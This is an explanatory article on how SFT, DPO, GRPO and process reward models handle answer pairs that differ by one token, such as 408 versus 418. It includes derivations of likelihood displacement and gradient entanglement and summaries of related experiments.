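# Training language models on corrections that change a single token, number, fact or step

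## One-token corrections and the ways of training on them

A large language model first learns to predict text one token at a time from a huge body of text, which gives it fluency and a good deal of knowledge. Developers then train it further on examples of answers they want and, often, answers they don't want. In many of these examples, the right and wrong answers differ only slightly, such as by one year in a date or one digit in the result of a multiplication. What the model learns from such a pair depends on how the training method uses a judgment of the answer to adjust the probabilities of individual tokens.

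Take a word problem. A school buys 17 boxes of pencils with 24 pencils in each, and the question is how many pencils that makes. One answer runs:

> There are 17 boxes with 24 pencils in each. 17 × 24 = 408. That is how many pencils the school has bought.

The other differs by a single digit:

> There are 17 boxes with 24 pencils in each. 17 × 24 = 418. That is how many pencils the school has bought.

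The correct product is 408. The locus of the error is the place where the two answers differ, the shared prefix is the identical text before it, and the shared suffix is the identical text after it. The edit distance between the answers, which is the number of character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other, is one. The closing sentence is the same in both answers but is true after 408 and false after 418, and every training method also has to handle that sentence.

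### Tokens and the probability of an answer

Language models work on tokens, which may be words, parts of words or digits. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) describes byte pair encoding, the usual way of making them. This method starts with a vocabulary of single characters and repeatedly adds a new token by merging the pair that most often appears side by side in a large sample of text, until the vocabulary reaches a set size. It treats numbers haphazardly, so 710 may get its own token while 711 does not.

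Many developers have since set rules for splitting numbers into tokens. Qwen models and the early Llama models give each digit its own token, as Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu (2026) report in *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models*. Newer Llama models and OpenAI's open models have a token for every number of one, two or three digits, so in Llama 3 the two answers, 408 and 418, differ in exactly one token. Gemma 2 splits numbers into digits and can produce only one digit at a time, as Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) explain in *Modular Arithmetic*. There the two answers differ only in the token for the middle digit. Some models add a token for the space before a number, so 100 takes four tokens in Mistral and Phi, according to *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026).

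How a tokenizer splits a number affects where mistakes fall. Singh and Strouse asked GPT-3.5 to add seven- to nine-digit numbers, which its tokenizer cut into three-digit chunks from the left. When the sum had more digits than either number being added, the model got 8.25% right, and in practically every wrong answer the first three digits (the first token) were correct and the fourth was wrong. The model dates from March 2023 and its scores are out of date, but they show an error exactly at a token boundary. A model may still represent a one-token number in parts. Baeumel and colleagues found separate groups of neurons for units, tens and hundreds in models that write three-digit numbers as single tokens. In one of their examples, swapping the activity of the units group during 347 + 231 changed the output from 578 to 573. They tested only addition and subtraction, so it is a guess that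 408 and 418 are related in the same way when the model multiplies.

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one computed from the prompt and everything written so far. In logarithms the product becomes a sum:

$$\log \pi(y\mid x)=\sum_{t}\log \pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Here π is the model, *x* the prompt, *y* the answer and *y<sub>t</sub>* its *t*-th token. Suppose a model that writes numbers as single tokens gives the correct number, 408, a probability of 0.6 and the wrong one, 418, a probability of 0.1. The tokens before the number have the same probability in both answers because their context is identical. If we assume that the closing sentence is also equally likely after either number, the right answer is six times as likely as the wrong one, and that ratio comes entirely from one token. This assumption may not hold, because the closing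 sentence follows a different number in each answer.

### Four ways of training on the pair

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training models for mathematics, puts the common methods into one form. Each changes the model's parameters θ along a weighted sum over tokens:

$$\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t} w_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

A positive weight *w<sub>t</sub>* pushes a token's probability up, and a negative weight pushes it down. The methods differ in where the answers come from and how they set the weights.

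Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains only on the right answer and gives every token, including "There", "boxes" and "408", a weight of 1, although the probability of a token that the model already predicts with near certainty can rise very little. The number 418 never appears in the data, so its probability falls only because the probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to one and the probability of 408 rises.

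A preference pair contains both answers, with the 408 answer marked as chosen and the 418 answer as rejected. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, devised a loss (a quantity that training makes as small as possible) for such pairs, known as DPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

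The chosen answer is *y<sub>c</sub>* and the rejected one is *y<sub>r</sub>*. The model in training is π<sub>θ</sub>, and π<sub>ref</sub> is a fixed reference model, normally the same model after SFT. Each fraction divides an answer's probability under the model in training by its probability under the reference model. The difference between the two logarithms is the margin, which measures how much training has raised the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. The number β scales the margin, and a large β keeps the model close to the reference. The logistic function σ turns the scaled margin into a predicted probability that a judge prefers the chosen answer. The negative logarithm makes the loss large when that probability is low, and 𝔼 averages over all the pairs.

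At the start of training the model equals its reference, so both fractions are 1 and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. With β = 0.1, doubling the probability of the 408 answer and halving that of the 418 answer lowers the loss to about 0.63. Halving the probability of the 408 answer and cutting that of the 418 answer to an eighth gives the same loss, so the loss can fall even when the chosen answer becomes less likely.

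In Rafailov and colleagues' derivation, the gradient of the loss raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one with equal weight, which is larger when the model ranks the pair wrongly. On the pencil problem, the two effects cancel on the shared prefix, while the log-probability of the token 408 goes up and that of 418 goes down. The closing sentence becomes more likely after 408 and less likely after 418, and these effects need not cancel because the contexts differ. The same is true of the final 8 in a model that tokenizes numbers digit by digit. The method remains in use. In *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training, Lambert names Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, both from 2025, as models whose developers applied it after SFT, but regards it as a path to a solid model and not to the best one.

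In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and is trained with a reward. An outcome reward depends only on the final result, such as 1 for 408 and 0 for anything else. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, samples a group of answers to one prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If six of eight answers give 408 and two give 418, the average is 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer gets a weight of about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. Every token in an answer receives the same weight. *VeriGate* (2026) points out that this leaves no explicit mechanism for crediting single steps. If all eight answers are right, each reward equals the average and the group provides no training signal.

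A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a solution separately. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained one on human labels that mark each step as positive, negative or neutral and stop at the first wrong step. They score a whole solution by multiplying the PRM's probabilities that each step is correct. Step labels mean different things in different PRMs. In *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) distinguish labels for local correctness from value labels, which measure a step's expected contribution to the final answer. The opening sentence about 17 boxes is correct, so its correctness label is 1, but if six of eight continuations from it reach 408, its value label is 0.75. A PRM doesn't change the answering model by itself, but developers can use it to pick among finished answers or as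 the reward in reinforcement learning.

*DeepSeekMath* also describes a version of GRPO with step rewards, in which a token's weight is the sum of the normalized rewards of its own step and all later steps. Suppose the three sentences of the 418 answer have normalized rewards of 0.5, −2 and −0.5. The tokens of the opening sentence then get −2, those of the multiplication −2.5, and those of the closing sentence −0.5. Training pushes the true opening sentence down nearly as hard as the faulty multiplication, although right answers in the same group may push the opening sentence back up. Step rewards do keep the penalty for the mistake off the words that come after it.

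| Method | Shared prefix | The product | Closing sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the 408 answer | up | 408 up | up after 408 |
| DPO on the pair | pushes cancel | 408 up, 418 down | up after 408, down after 418 |
| GRPO, outcome reward | up in right answers, down in wrong ones | 408 up, 418 down | up after 408, down after 418 |
| GRPO, step rewards | depends on the rewards of all the steps | depends on this step and the closing one | depends on its own reward only |

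On this artificial example, GRPO with an outcome reward behaves much like DPO. If all eight sampled answers open with the same words, the six advantages of +0.58 and the two of −1.73 on those words cancel. Real samples differ in wording from the first sentence on, so harmless phrases in a wrong answer take the full penalty, with no identical phrase in a right answer to offset it.

### Levels of feedback and the assignment of credit

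Sequence-level feedback gives one signal for the whole answer, such as a preference label or an outcome reward. Step-level feedback gives one signal for each reasoning step. It would mark all of "17 × 24 = 418" as wrong, although "17 × 24 =" contains no error. Token-level feedback gives each token its own signal and could single out 418, or the digit 1 within it. SFT doesn't fit neatly into this classification because it supplies a target for every token but doesn't evaluate any of them.

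The credit assignment problem is working out which parts of an answer made it right or wrong. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on the subject, defines a unit's credit as the difference in expected reward between keeping the unit and replacing it with an alternative, when everything before it is fixed and the model writes the rest. The credit depends on the alternative and on how the model continues. Replacing 408 with 418 loses the entire reward if the model always carries on to the closing sentence, but loses less on average if the model sometimes stops to recheck the product.

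Length makes the problem worse. Zhang considers equal credit for all tokens crude but workable for shorter answers. However, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 averages about 23,000 tokens on problems from the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, and a single outcome reward provides very little information about any one of them. A pair like the one about the pencils is a special case. Its two answers differ in only one place, so a sequence-level label is enough to locate the error, though training does not necessarily use that information. Zhang also relates a theoretical result that DPO implicitly learns a value for each token, in the ratio between the trained model's probability and the reference model's, but describes this credit as hard to extract.

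### Three senses of learning the locus of the error

To say that a model has learned where the mistake was can mean any of the following:

- (a) The right token becomes likelier at that position while the rest of the answer holds. To test this, an experimenter compares the probabilities of 408, 418 and the surrounding words before and after training.
- (b) The same kind of mistake becomes rarer on new problems. The test is a set of fresh multiplications, such as 23 × 18.
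- (c) The model can point to the mistake when someone shows it the wrong answer. The test is to present the 418 answer and ask which step is wrong.

Training on a correction can succeed in one sense and fail in another. A model can memorize that 408 follows "17 × 24 =" and still multiply other numbers as badly as before, which is (a) without (b). Conversely, a model that learns to write out 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68 before adding them may make fewer mistakes everywhere, yet become less likely to write 408 straight after "17 × 24 =" because it now tends to write something else there.

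Finding an error also takes more than the ability to do the arithmetic. Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *The Validation Gap*, gave four small models short solutions to word problems, some with a slip such as "5 + 8 = 16". Qwen-2.5-1.5B judged both the correct and the faulty version correctly in only about 60% of pairs, compared with 99% for a version of the same size trained for mathematics. To detect errors, the models relied on components in their middle layers that check whether the numbers in a solution match on the surface. They computed the result of the sum mostly in higher layers, after that check. The models had at most 3.8 billion parameters and worked on template problems, so the percentages do not carry over to large models, but they do show that a model can be able to do a calculation and still miss an error in it.

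Detection also depends on whose mistake it is. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) showed that models often correct an error that appears to come from a user but leave the identical error uncorrected in their own output. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports that this blind spot averaged 64.5% across fourteen open models, and that adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%. This means the models were able to correct such errors but often didn't in ordinary generation. A model could pass the test for (c) on a 418 answer that a user pastes in, yet write 418 itself and continue to the closing sentence without correcting it.

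## Derivations: what a whole-answer loss does to a one-token difference

DPO's loss can improve while the right answer becomes less likely, as long as the wrong answer's probability falls faster. Researchers call this likelihood displacement, and it occurs especially when the two answers are nearly identical. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, credit the early observation to Pal and colleagues, who saw the chosen answer's log-probability fall during DPO when the edit distance within each pair was small. Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026), in *GAW-PO*, still list it as a known side effect of such losses. If it occurred on the pencil problem, training a model to prefer 408 to 418 would make the whole 408 answer less likely. The algebra of one training step shows how that can happen and how the probability of the number itself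 changes.

### One training step

Let *g<sub>c</sub>* be the gradient of the chosen answer's log-probability and *g<sub>r</sub>* that of the rejected answer's. Each has one entry per parameter of the model and points in the direction that raises its answer fastest. With learning rate η, a DPO step on one pair moves the parameters by

$$\Delta\theta=C\,(g_c-g_r),\qquad C=\eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\cdot\text{margin})$$

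The margin is zero at the start of training, so *C* begins at ηβ/2 and shrinks as the model learns to separate the pair. For a small step, the change in an answer's log-probability is approximately the inner product of its gradient with Δθ (multiply matching entries and add them up):

$$\Delta\log\pi(y_c\mid x)\approx C\left(\lVert g_c\rVert^2-\langle g_c,g_r\rangle\right)$$

$$\Delta\log\pi(y_r\mid x)\approx C\left(\langle g_c,g_r\rangle-\lVert g_r\rVert^2\right)$$

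Each answer's change contains the other answer's gradient. Yuan and colleagues named this dependence gradient entanglement, and they show that it arises in any loss built on the gap between the two log-probabilities. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) derives the same terms for probabilities in place of logarithms, which multiplies each answer's change by its current probability. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives the change in the gap, *C*‖*g<sub>c</sub>* − *g<sub>r</sub>*‖², which is never negative. The loss therefore improves to first order whatever happens to the individual answers, and there are three possible outcomes:

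| Inner product of the two gradients | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| No larger than either squared length | rises | falls |
| Between ‖*g<sub>c</sub>*‖² and a larger ‖*g<sub>r</sub>*‖² | falls | falls further |
| Between ‖*g<sub>r</sub>*‖² and a larger ‖*g<sub>c</sub>*‖² | rises further | rises |

Even when the two gradients are similar, the update pulls the chosen answer down only if the rejected gradient is longer, because their inner product can't exceed the product of their lengths. If the chosen gradient has length 1, the rejected gradient has length 1.25, and their cosine similarity is 0.9, the inner product is 1.125. The chosen answer then loses 0.125 (in units of *C*) and the rejected one loses about 0.44. If both lengths were 1, the chosen answer would gain 0.1.

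Yuan and colleagues report that the rejected gradient is often longer in practice. When they trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B with DPO on paired summaries, the chosen and rejected answers tended to lose probability together.

### Before, at and after the differing token

For a pair that differs at a single position *m*, the two gradients split into three parts.

Before *m*, the two gradients are identical, so they cancel exactly in Δθ. As *TAB-PO* (Fodeh, Ma and colleagues, 2026) points out, DPO therefore cannot directly make a shared opening more likely when the model assigns it low probability.

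At *m* the context is still the same and only the token differs. A model gives every possible token a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Suppose that training can adjust these logits freely. The gradient of log *p*(right) is then 1 − *p*(right) for the right token's own logit and −*p*(*j*) for the logit of every other token *j*. When the wrong token's gradient is subtracted from this, only +1 for the right token and −1 for the wrong one remain. The right token's log-probability therefore changes by

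$$\Delta\log p(\text{right})\approx C\left(1-p(\text{right})+p(\text{wrong})\right)$$

This can't be negative. Yuan and colleagues swap the two probabilities in their main text, printing 1 + *p*(right) − *p*(wrong), but the derivation in their appendix agrees with the version here. The slip changes how much the right token rises, but not their conclusion that it rises. In the correct version, the push is strongest when the model is most wrong. If the model gives 408, the right token, a probability of 0.6 and 418 a probability of 0.3, 408 gains 0.7. If those probabilities are swapped, it gains 1.3.

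After *m*, the two answers contain the same words, but those words follow different numbers. Yuan and colleagues adopt Pal and colleagues' assumption that each shared word is at least as likely after the right token as after the wrong one, and that every alternative to it is at most as likely. Suppose that each position in the suffix has only two possible tokens, and that the one in the text has a probability of 0.9 after the right number, 408, and 0.8 after the wrong one, 418. The gradients of its log-probability over the two logits are then (0.1, −0.1) for the chosen answer and (0.2, −0.2) for the rejected one. They point the same way, but the rejected gradient is twice as long because 0.8 is twice as far from 1 as 0.9 is. A small step along the chosen gradient minus the rejected one changes the token's log-probability after 408 by 0.02 − 0.04 = −0.02 per unit of step size, and after 418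 by 0.04 − 0.08 = −0.04.

Adding up the positions gives the change in each answer, again in units of *C*:

| Shared tokens after the number | The number 408 | Whole 408 answer | Whole 418 answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.7 | +0.7 | −1.3 | +2.0 |
| 10 | +0.7 | +0.5 | −1.7 | +2.2 |
| 35 | +0.7 | 0 | −2.7 | +2.7 |
| 100 | +0.7 | −1.3 | −5.3 | +4.0 |

Once the suffix exceeds 35 tokens, the right answer as a whole becomes less likely, although the correction is as strong as ever. The gap grows most in the last row, where the probability of the right answer also falls most. The place of the error matters as much as its size. An answer that ends with the number has no suffix that could become less likely, but if the answer goes on to explain the result, the explanation can become less likely as the correction becomes more likely. In the terms of the first section, the model has learned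 only half of sense (a), because the right token is likelier at its position but the rest of the answer is less likely.

The figure of 35 depends heavily on the probabilities the model gives the suffix tokens. With probabilities of 0.99 and 0.98 in place of 0.9 and 0.8, each token loses only 0.0002, and it would take 3,500 of them to cancel the gain on 408. If the closing sentence is equally likely after both numbers, nothing is lost. If it is more likely after the wrong number, the signs reverse and the suffix's probability rises in both answers. A stock phrase such as "That is how many pencils the school has bought" probably does little harm. The danger is greater with text that is hard to predict and fits the right number better than the wrong one.

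### What the derivation leaves out

The suffix result also rests on an idealization in the proof. Yuan and colleagues give each context its own probabilities, but then subtract the two gradients as if both contexts used the same logits. If the logits were separate, the two answers would share no parameters after *m*. Each suffix token in the example would then gain 0.02 after 408 and lose 0.08 after 418, as one would expect from the signs of the training weights alone.

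A real model lies between these extremes. Suppose a fraction κ of any push in one context carries over to the other. A suffix token after 408 then changes by 0.02 − 0.04κ, so it falls only if κ is above one half. If only the final layer is trainable and the two hidden states (the vectors from which that layer computes the logits) have equal length, κ is their cosine similarity. The hidden states may well be very similar after a one-digit change, which would explain why near-identical answers are prone to displacement. Razin and colleagues have built a score based on embedding similarity to flag pairs at risk.

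Because tokens share weights, training can also change the probabilities of the prefix tokens, even though their own gradients cancel. In a model that writes one digit at a time, the correction favors 0 over 1 in the middle of the number. The model uses the same output weights for the 1 in "17 boxes", so training against 1 in the number can also lower its probability there, to the extent that the hidden states overlap and the model isn't already certain of that token. Yuan and colleagues prove that in such a model the probability of the token at *m* still moves in the right direction when that token is the last one in the answer, but the probability of the whole answer may not. This problem is more likely with a longer prefix. Their proof assumes that the model spreads its probability evenly over a set of candidate tokens, but the formula for the change at *m* holds for any probabilities.

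These derivations describe one small step on one pair. Real training takes thousands of steps on batches of different pairs, and widely used optimizers rescale each parameter's gradient separately, so the plain inner product no longer gives the exact change. The equations are therefore more useful for explaining the direction of each effect than for predicting when one will outweigh another. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment with GPT-2, the chosen answer's probability sometimes fell when the measured gradients satisfied the condition for it to rise, and they suggest that the first-order approximation was too loose.

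The derivations also can't show whether the model gets better at arithmetic. With free logits, the logits for "17 × 24 =" have no connection with those for "23 × 18 =", and with frozen hidden states, the model can't improve how it calculates. The theory therefore covers the probabilities of the answers in the pair, but not whether the model will make fewer such mistakes on new problems or be able to point one out.

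### Changing the balance between the answers

Other losses of this family give the two gradients different weights. If *d<sub>c</sub>* is the weight on the chosen gradient and *d<sub>r</sub>* that on the rejected one, the change in the chosen answer becomes

$$\Delta\log\pi(y_c\mid x)\approx\eta\left(d_c\lVert g_c\rVert^2-d_r\langle g_c,g_r\rangle\right)$$

and that in the rejected answer changes in the same way. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, turn this into a range for the ratio of the weights. When the inner product is positive, the chosen answer doesn't fall and the rejected one doesn't rise if

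$$\frac{\langle g_c,g_r\rangle}{\lVert g_c\rVert^2}\;\le\;\frac{d_c}{d_r}\;\le\;\frac{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}{\langle g_c,g_r\rangle}$$

They call the range the disentanglement band. It narrows as the two gradients align and closes when they are parallel. In the pencil example with 100 suffix tokens, the band runs from about 1.6 to 2.5 if the model predicts the prefix almost perfectly and a single other number takes the remaining probability of 0.1 at *m*. DPO's ratio is always 1, which is below the band, so the probability of both answers falls. A single suffix token has no band because its two gradients are parallel. Its probability falls in both answers when the ratio is below 2, stays the same at 2, and rises in both above 2.

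Several methods add a likelihood term, which rewards the chosen answer's log-probability directly, as SFT does. This increases *d<sub>c</sub>* and leaves *d<sub>r</sub>* unchanged. It also breaks the cancellation before *m*, so the shared prefix gets an upward push that it doesn't get from DPO. Pal and colleagues' remedy, as Yuan and colleagues describe it, is a penalty that applies only when the chosen answer's probability falls below its probability under the reference model.

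The likelihood term easily overshoots. With β = 0.1, the weight that DPO puts on each answer starts at 0.05. Yuan and colleagues gave the likelihood term a weight of 1 in their tests, and adding that to the chosen answer's weight would make the ratio of chosen to rejected weight 21. The whole 418 answer would then become more likely along with the 408 answer. In Pythia-2.8B, Chen and colleagues found that DPO often made both answers less likely, while CPO, which includes a likelihood term, could make both more likely. This is less of a problem for a one-token correction because the gradients for 408 and 418 oppose each other at *m*, so the probability of 418 there keeps falling at any ratio. The wrong answer gains only through the words it shares with the right one.

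Chen and colleagues also tried rebalancing the weights during training to keep the ratio near the middle of the band. On Mistral 7B, this raised DPO's average score over six benchmarks from 24.3 to 36.4. However, the unbalanced run scored only 22.7% on ARC, a multiple-choice science test, about what guessing would give, so most of the gain came from fixing a failed run. On Qwen2.5-7B, the average rose by 0.5 points. The training data were general preference pairs, so the scores are weak evidence about small corrections.

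**Length normalization.** SimPO and similar methods divide each answer's log-probability by its number of tokens, so the ratio of the weights is |*y<sub>r</sub>*| / |*y<sub>c</sub>*|. That helps when one answer is much longer than the other. The 408 and 418 answers have the same number of tokens, so the ratio is 1 and the condition is the same as for DPO. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports on a loss that combines length normalization with a likelihood term. The implied reward for chosen answers stayed between −0.072 and +0.052, while that for rejected answers fell to −14.2. The paper didn't test the loss without the likelihood term, but for pairs of equal length the algebra implies that this term, rather than length normalization, kept the chosen reward near zero.

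**Masking.** A more direct remedy is to leave the shared tokens out of the loss. In the free-logit example, this keeps the gain of 0.7 on 408 and removes the push on the suffix, whatever its length. Yuan and colleagues sketch a version in which the model learns which tokens to keep, with a penalty on the number kept.

Masking can also make a model worse. *TD-DPO* (2026), a study of dialogue for autism intervention, compared its method with a strict mask that gave shared tokens zero weight in both answers. The strict mask lowered the score on a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) from 92.31 to 87.91, and made the outputs longer and more repetitive. The paper concludes that shared tokens serve as anchors. The study had to change its code to apply token weights to both answers, so the gradients of an identical prefix need not cancel in TD-DPO itself. The drop could therefore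 come from masking the prefix, from masking shared tokens after the first difference, or from both. Dialogue replies differ in far more than one place, so the result suggests a risk for one-token pairs but doesn't establish it.

How a method identifies shared tokens also matters. Dutulescu and colleagues criticize an earlier method, AAO, which reduces the weight of a rejected token if a close match appears anywhere in the chosen answer. If a model writes each digit as a separate token, such a rule could reduce the weight of the wrong 1 in 418 because the chosen answer also contains a 1, in "17".

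Their own method, GAW-PO, uses gradients to scale the penalty on each rejected token. Before training, it measures how closely the token's gradient aligns with the gradient of the chosen answer in the same pair and with the average gradient over all chosen answers, and takes the higher value. It then multiplies the token's penalty by a weight between about 0.27, for the strongest alignment, and 0.73, for the strongest conflict. At a weight of 0.27, a suffix token in the example would gain 0.009 after 408 instead of losing 0.02, and it would also gain after 418. Because every weight is well below 1, the method shifts the overall balance toward the chosen answer, much as a likelihood term does. On a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, GAW-PO beat DPO by an average of 0.97 points across 11 benchmarks.

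### Where the lost probability goes

The probabilities of all possible answers sum to one, so if both answers in a pair become less likely, others must become more likely. At the position of the correction, the free-logit calculation shows exactly where the probability goes. The log-probability of every token other than 408 and 418 changes by *p*(418) − *p*(408). When the model already prefers 408, these other tokens all become a little less likely, and 408 gains all the probability that they and 418 lose. But suppose the model gives 408 a probability of 0.1, 418 a probability of 0.3 and a third number, 398, a probability of 0.6. The step then lowers the probability of 418 by 0.24, in units of *C*, and raises those of 408 and 398 by 0.12 each. Half of the lost probability goes to another wrong number because the pair contains no evidence against it. SFT on the 408 answer would have lowered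 the probability of 398. A correction therefore works best when the rejected token is the mistake the model tends to make.

A penalty without a matching reward in the same context has a stronger side effect. Lowering only one token's log-probability raises the logits of the others in proportion to their current probabilities, so the tokens that were already likely gain most. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect. It explains why, late in DPO training, every answer the study tracked could lose probability, including the chosen one, while outputs that were likely from the start gained it. The effect is stronger when the rejected answer is already improbable, and continued training makes that answer even less probable.

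Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, reach a different result. They first show that DPO's loss does not restore lost probability. If each answer has its own free parameter and no answer is chosen in one pair and rejected in another, the loss approaches its minimum whenever the probabilities of the rejected answers go to zero and those of the chosen answers stay above zero, however slightly. Nearly all the probability can then go to texts that never appeared in training. A larger β slows the approach to such a solution but doesn't rule it out.

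Fisch and colleagues use a bag-of-words model, in which a text's probability depends only on how often each token occurs in it, to see which texts gain probability. All tokens start equally likely, and the model trains with DPO on one pair of answers of equal length. Each step changes a token's score in proportion to how much more often it occurs in the chosen answer than in the rejected one. For the pencil pair, the score of 408 rises, the score of 418 falls by the same amount, and the other scores don't change. Fisch and colleagues prove that an upper bound on the chosen answer's probability falls with every step, and that probability moves toward a text that repeats the most distinctive token, here "408 408 408" and so on. The chosen answer loses probability faster when the two answers are similar.

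The bound starts far above the actual probability, so the right answer's probability doesn't fall at once. If the right answer has *n* tokens and contains 408 once, its log-probability rises as long as *p*(408) − *p*(418) is less than 1/*n*. For an answer of 20 tokens, training raises its probability until the model produces 408 about one time in twenty, then lowers it. Stopping early could avoid this, but Fisch and colleagues note that a stopping point that protects similar pairs may leave the model undertrained on pairs that differ more.

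A language model can make 408 more likely after "17 × 24 =" without making it more likely everywhere, so it doesn't have to end up repeating the number. A bag-of-words model has only one score for 408, so the correction makes the number more likely in every context.

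## Laboratory experiments: preferences between single tokens

A single-token answer has no shared suffix that could lose probability, so the derivations with free logits predict that training on a correction will raise the chosen token's probability. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) tested this case on real models in *Unintentional Unalignment* and found that the chosen token could lose nearly all its probability during training. Yuan and colleagues ran a similar test on GPT-2 and found that the chosen token gained probability.

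### One prompt and two one-token answers

Razin and colleagues used 1,000 prompts that each quote a statement and ask whether the model would say it. They began with one pass of SFT, picking the right answer to each prompt at random from a short list: "No", "Never", "Maybe" or "Perhaps" for statements that the end justifies the means, and "Yes", "Sure" or a similar word for the others. They then ran 100 steps of DPO on one prompt with one pair, such as "No" over "Never". They repeated this ten times for each model and pair, with different prompts, and dropped any run in which the loss rose at some step. At least five runs remained in every setting.

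| Model | Chosen over rejected | Largest fall of the chosen token | Its change from start to step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | +0.18 |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | not given |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | +0.71 |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | +0.84 |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | not given |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | +0.86 |

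The third column gives the largest drop in probability between any two steps, averaged over runs, so the first number is a peak, not the starting probability. In OLMo-1B, the probability of "Yes" started at about 0.1, rose by 0.87 within five steps and then fell to 0.27, still above where it began. The last column comes from the study's lists of the three tokens that gained the most probability. In two settings, the chosen token had usually dropped off the list by step 100.

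Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" initially made it more likely to answer "Yes". By step 5, the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 on average, and it was among the top gainers in all eight remaining runs. Razin and colleagues call a shift to an answer with a different meaning catastrophic, and a shift to a synonym benign. But by step 25, "Yes" was no longer among the top gainers, and "no" with a leading space had gained 0.90. The tokenizer treats "No", "no" and the same words with a leading space as different tokens. By step 100, most of the probability in all six settings was on some spelling of the chosen word.

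The probabilities also swung back and forth in models that had skipped SFT. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" had risen by 0.88 at step 5. It lost nearly all of that gain to "certain" by step 25, but by step 100 it was 0.99 above its starting value. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never" with IPO, a different loss that aims for a fixed margin, the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.50 at step 25. These experiments show that several causes proposed earlier are not necessary. Displacement can occur without an SFT phase, a large dataset or a long answer, even in a model with 8 billion parameters that has only one example to learn.

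### How a third token gains probability

The free-logit derivation leaves out the fact that tokens share a hidden state. A model computes the logit of each token *z* as the inner product of the hidden state *h* and that token's output embedding *W<sub>z</sub>*, a vector of the same length. If training can change both, the log-probability of the chosen token *c* changes, when the rejected token is *r*, by

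$$\Delta\log p(c)\approx C\left[\left(1-p(c)+p(r)\right)\lVert h\rVert^2+\langle W_c-\bar W,\;W_c-W_r\rangle\right]$$

where $\bar W$ is the average output embedding, weighted by the tokens' current probabilities. The first term is the free-logit result multiplied by the squared length of the hidden state, and it can't be negative. The second comes from the movement of the hidden state, and it can.

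Suppose that each embedding is a single number: −2 for "Never", −1 for "No" and +1 for "Yes". The hidden state starts at zero, so the three words are equally likely. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden state by −1 − (−2) = +1, in units of *C*. The logit of "Yes" rises by 1, while those of "No" and "Never" fall by 1 and 2. After the softmax, the log-probability of "Yes" has risen by 5/3, while those of "No" and "Never" have fallen by 1/3 and 4/3. The loss falls because the gap between "No" and "Never" has grown by 1, even though "No" has become less likely.

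In every model and pair they trained, Razin and colleagues found that the difference between the chosen and rejected tokens' embeddings was mostly perpendicular to the chosen token's embedding, so unrelated words could gain a lot of probability. This fits the explanation but doesn't test it, because they didn't vary the embeddings. Freezing the hidden state would be a more direct test. Razin and colleagues prove that the chosen token would then never lose probability, but they don't report running this experiment.

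The same could happen with numbers. If a model's embeddings placed numbers in order of size along a line, training it to prefer 408 to 418 would push the hidden state toward smaller numbers, which would raise the logit of 398 more than that of 408. This is a guess, because neither group trained on pairs of numbers.

### Adding shared words to the answer

Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 small, first with SFT and then with DPO, to label short statements taken from tweets as positive or negative. The rejected answer always gave the opposite label. They wrote the answers in four formats that differ in how much text the two answers share:

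- **Single token:** "Positive"
- **Short suffix:** "Positive sentiment"
- **Long suffix:** "Positive sentiment based on my judgement"
- **Prefix and suffix:** "It has a positive sentiment based on my judgement"

The log-probability of the chosen answer rose only in the single-token format. It fell with the short suffix and fell further with the long one. The cosine similarity between the gradients of the two answers increased in the same order. It soon dropped below zero and stayed there with single tokens, but was positive with the short suffix and higher with the long one.

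For one example in the fourth format, Yuan and colleagues also compared the gradient of each token in the chosen answer with that of each token in the rejected one. The similarity was negative between "positive" and "negative". It was much higher between the two occurrences of a shared word, and close to 1 for some words. This matches the derivation, which predicts that the two answers' gradients point in opposite directions at the error and in nearly the same direction everywhere else.

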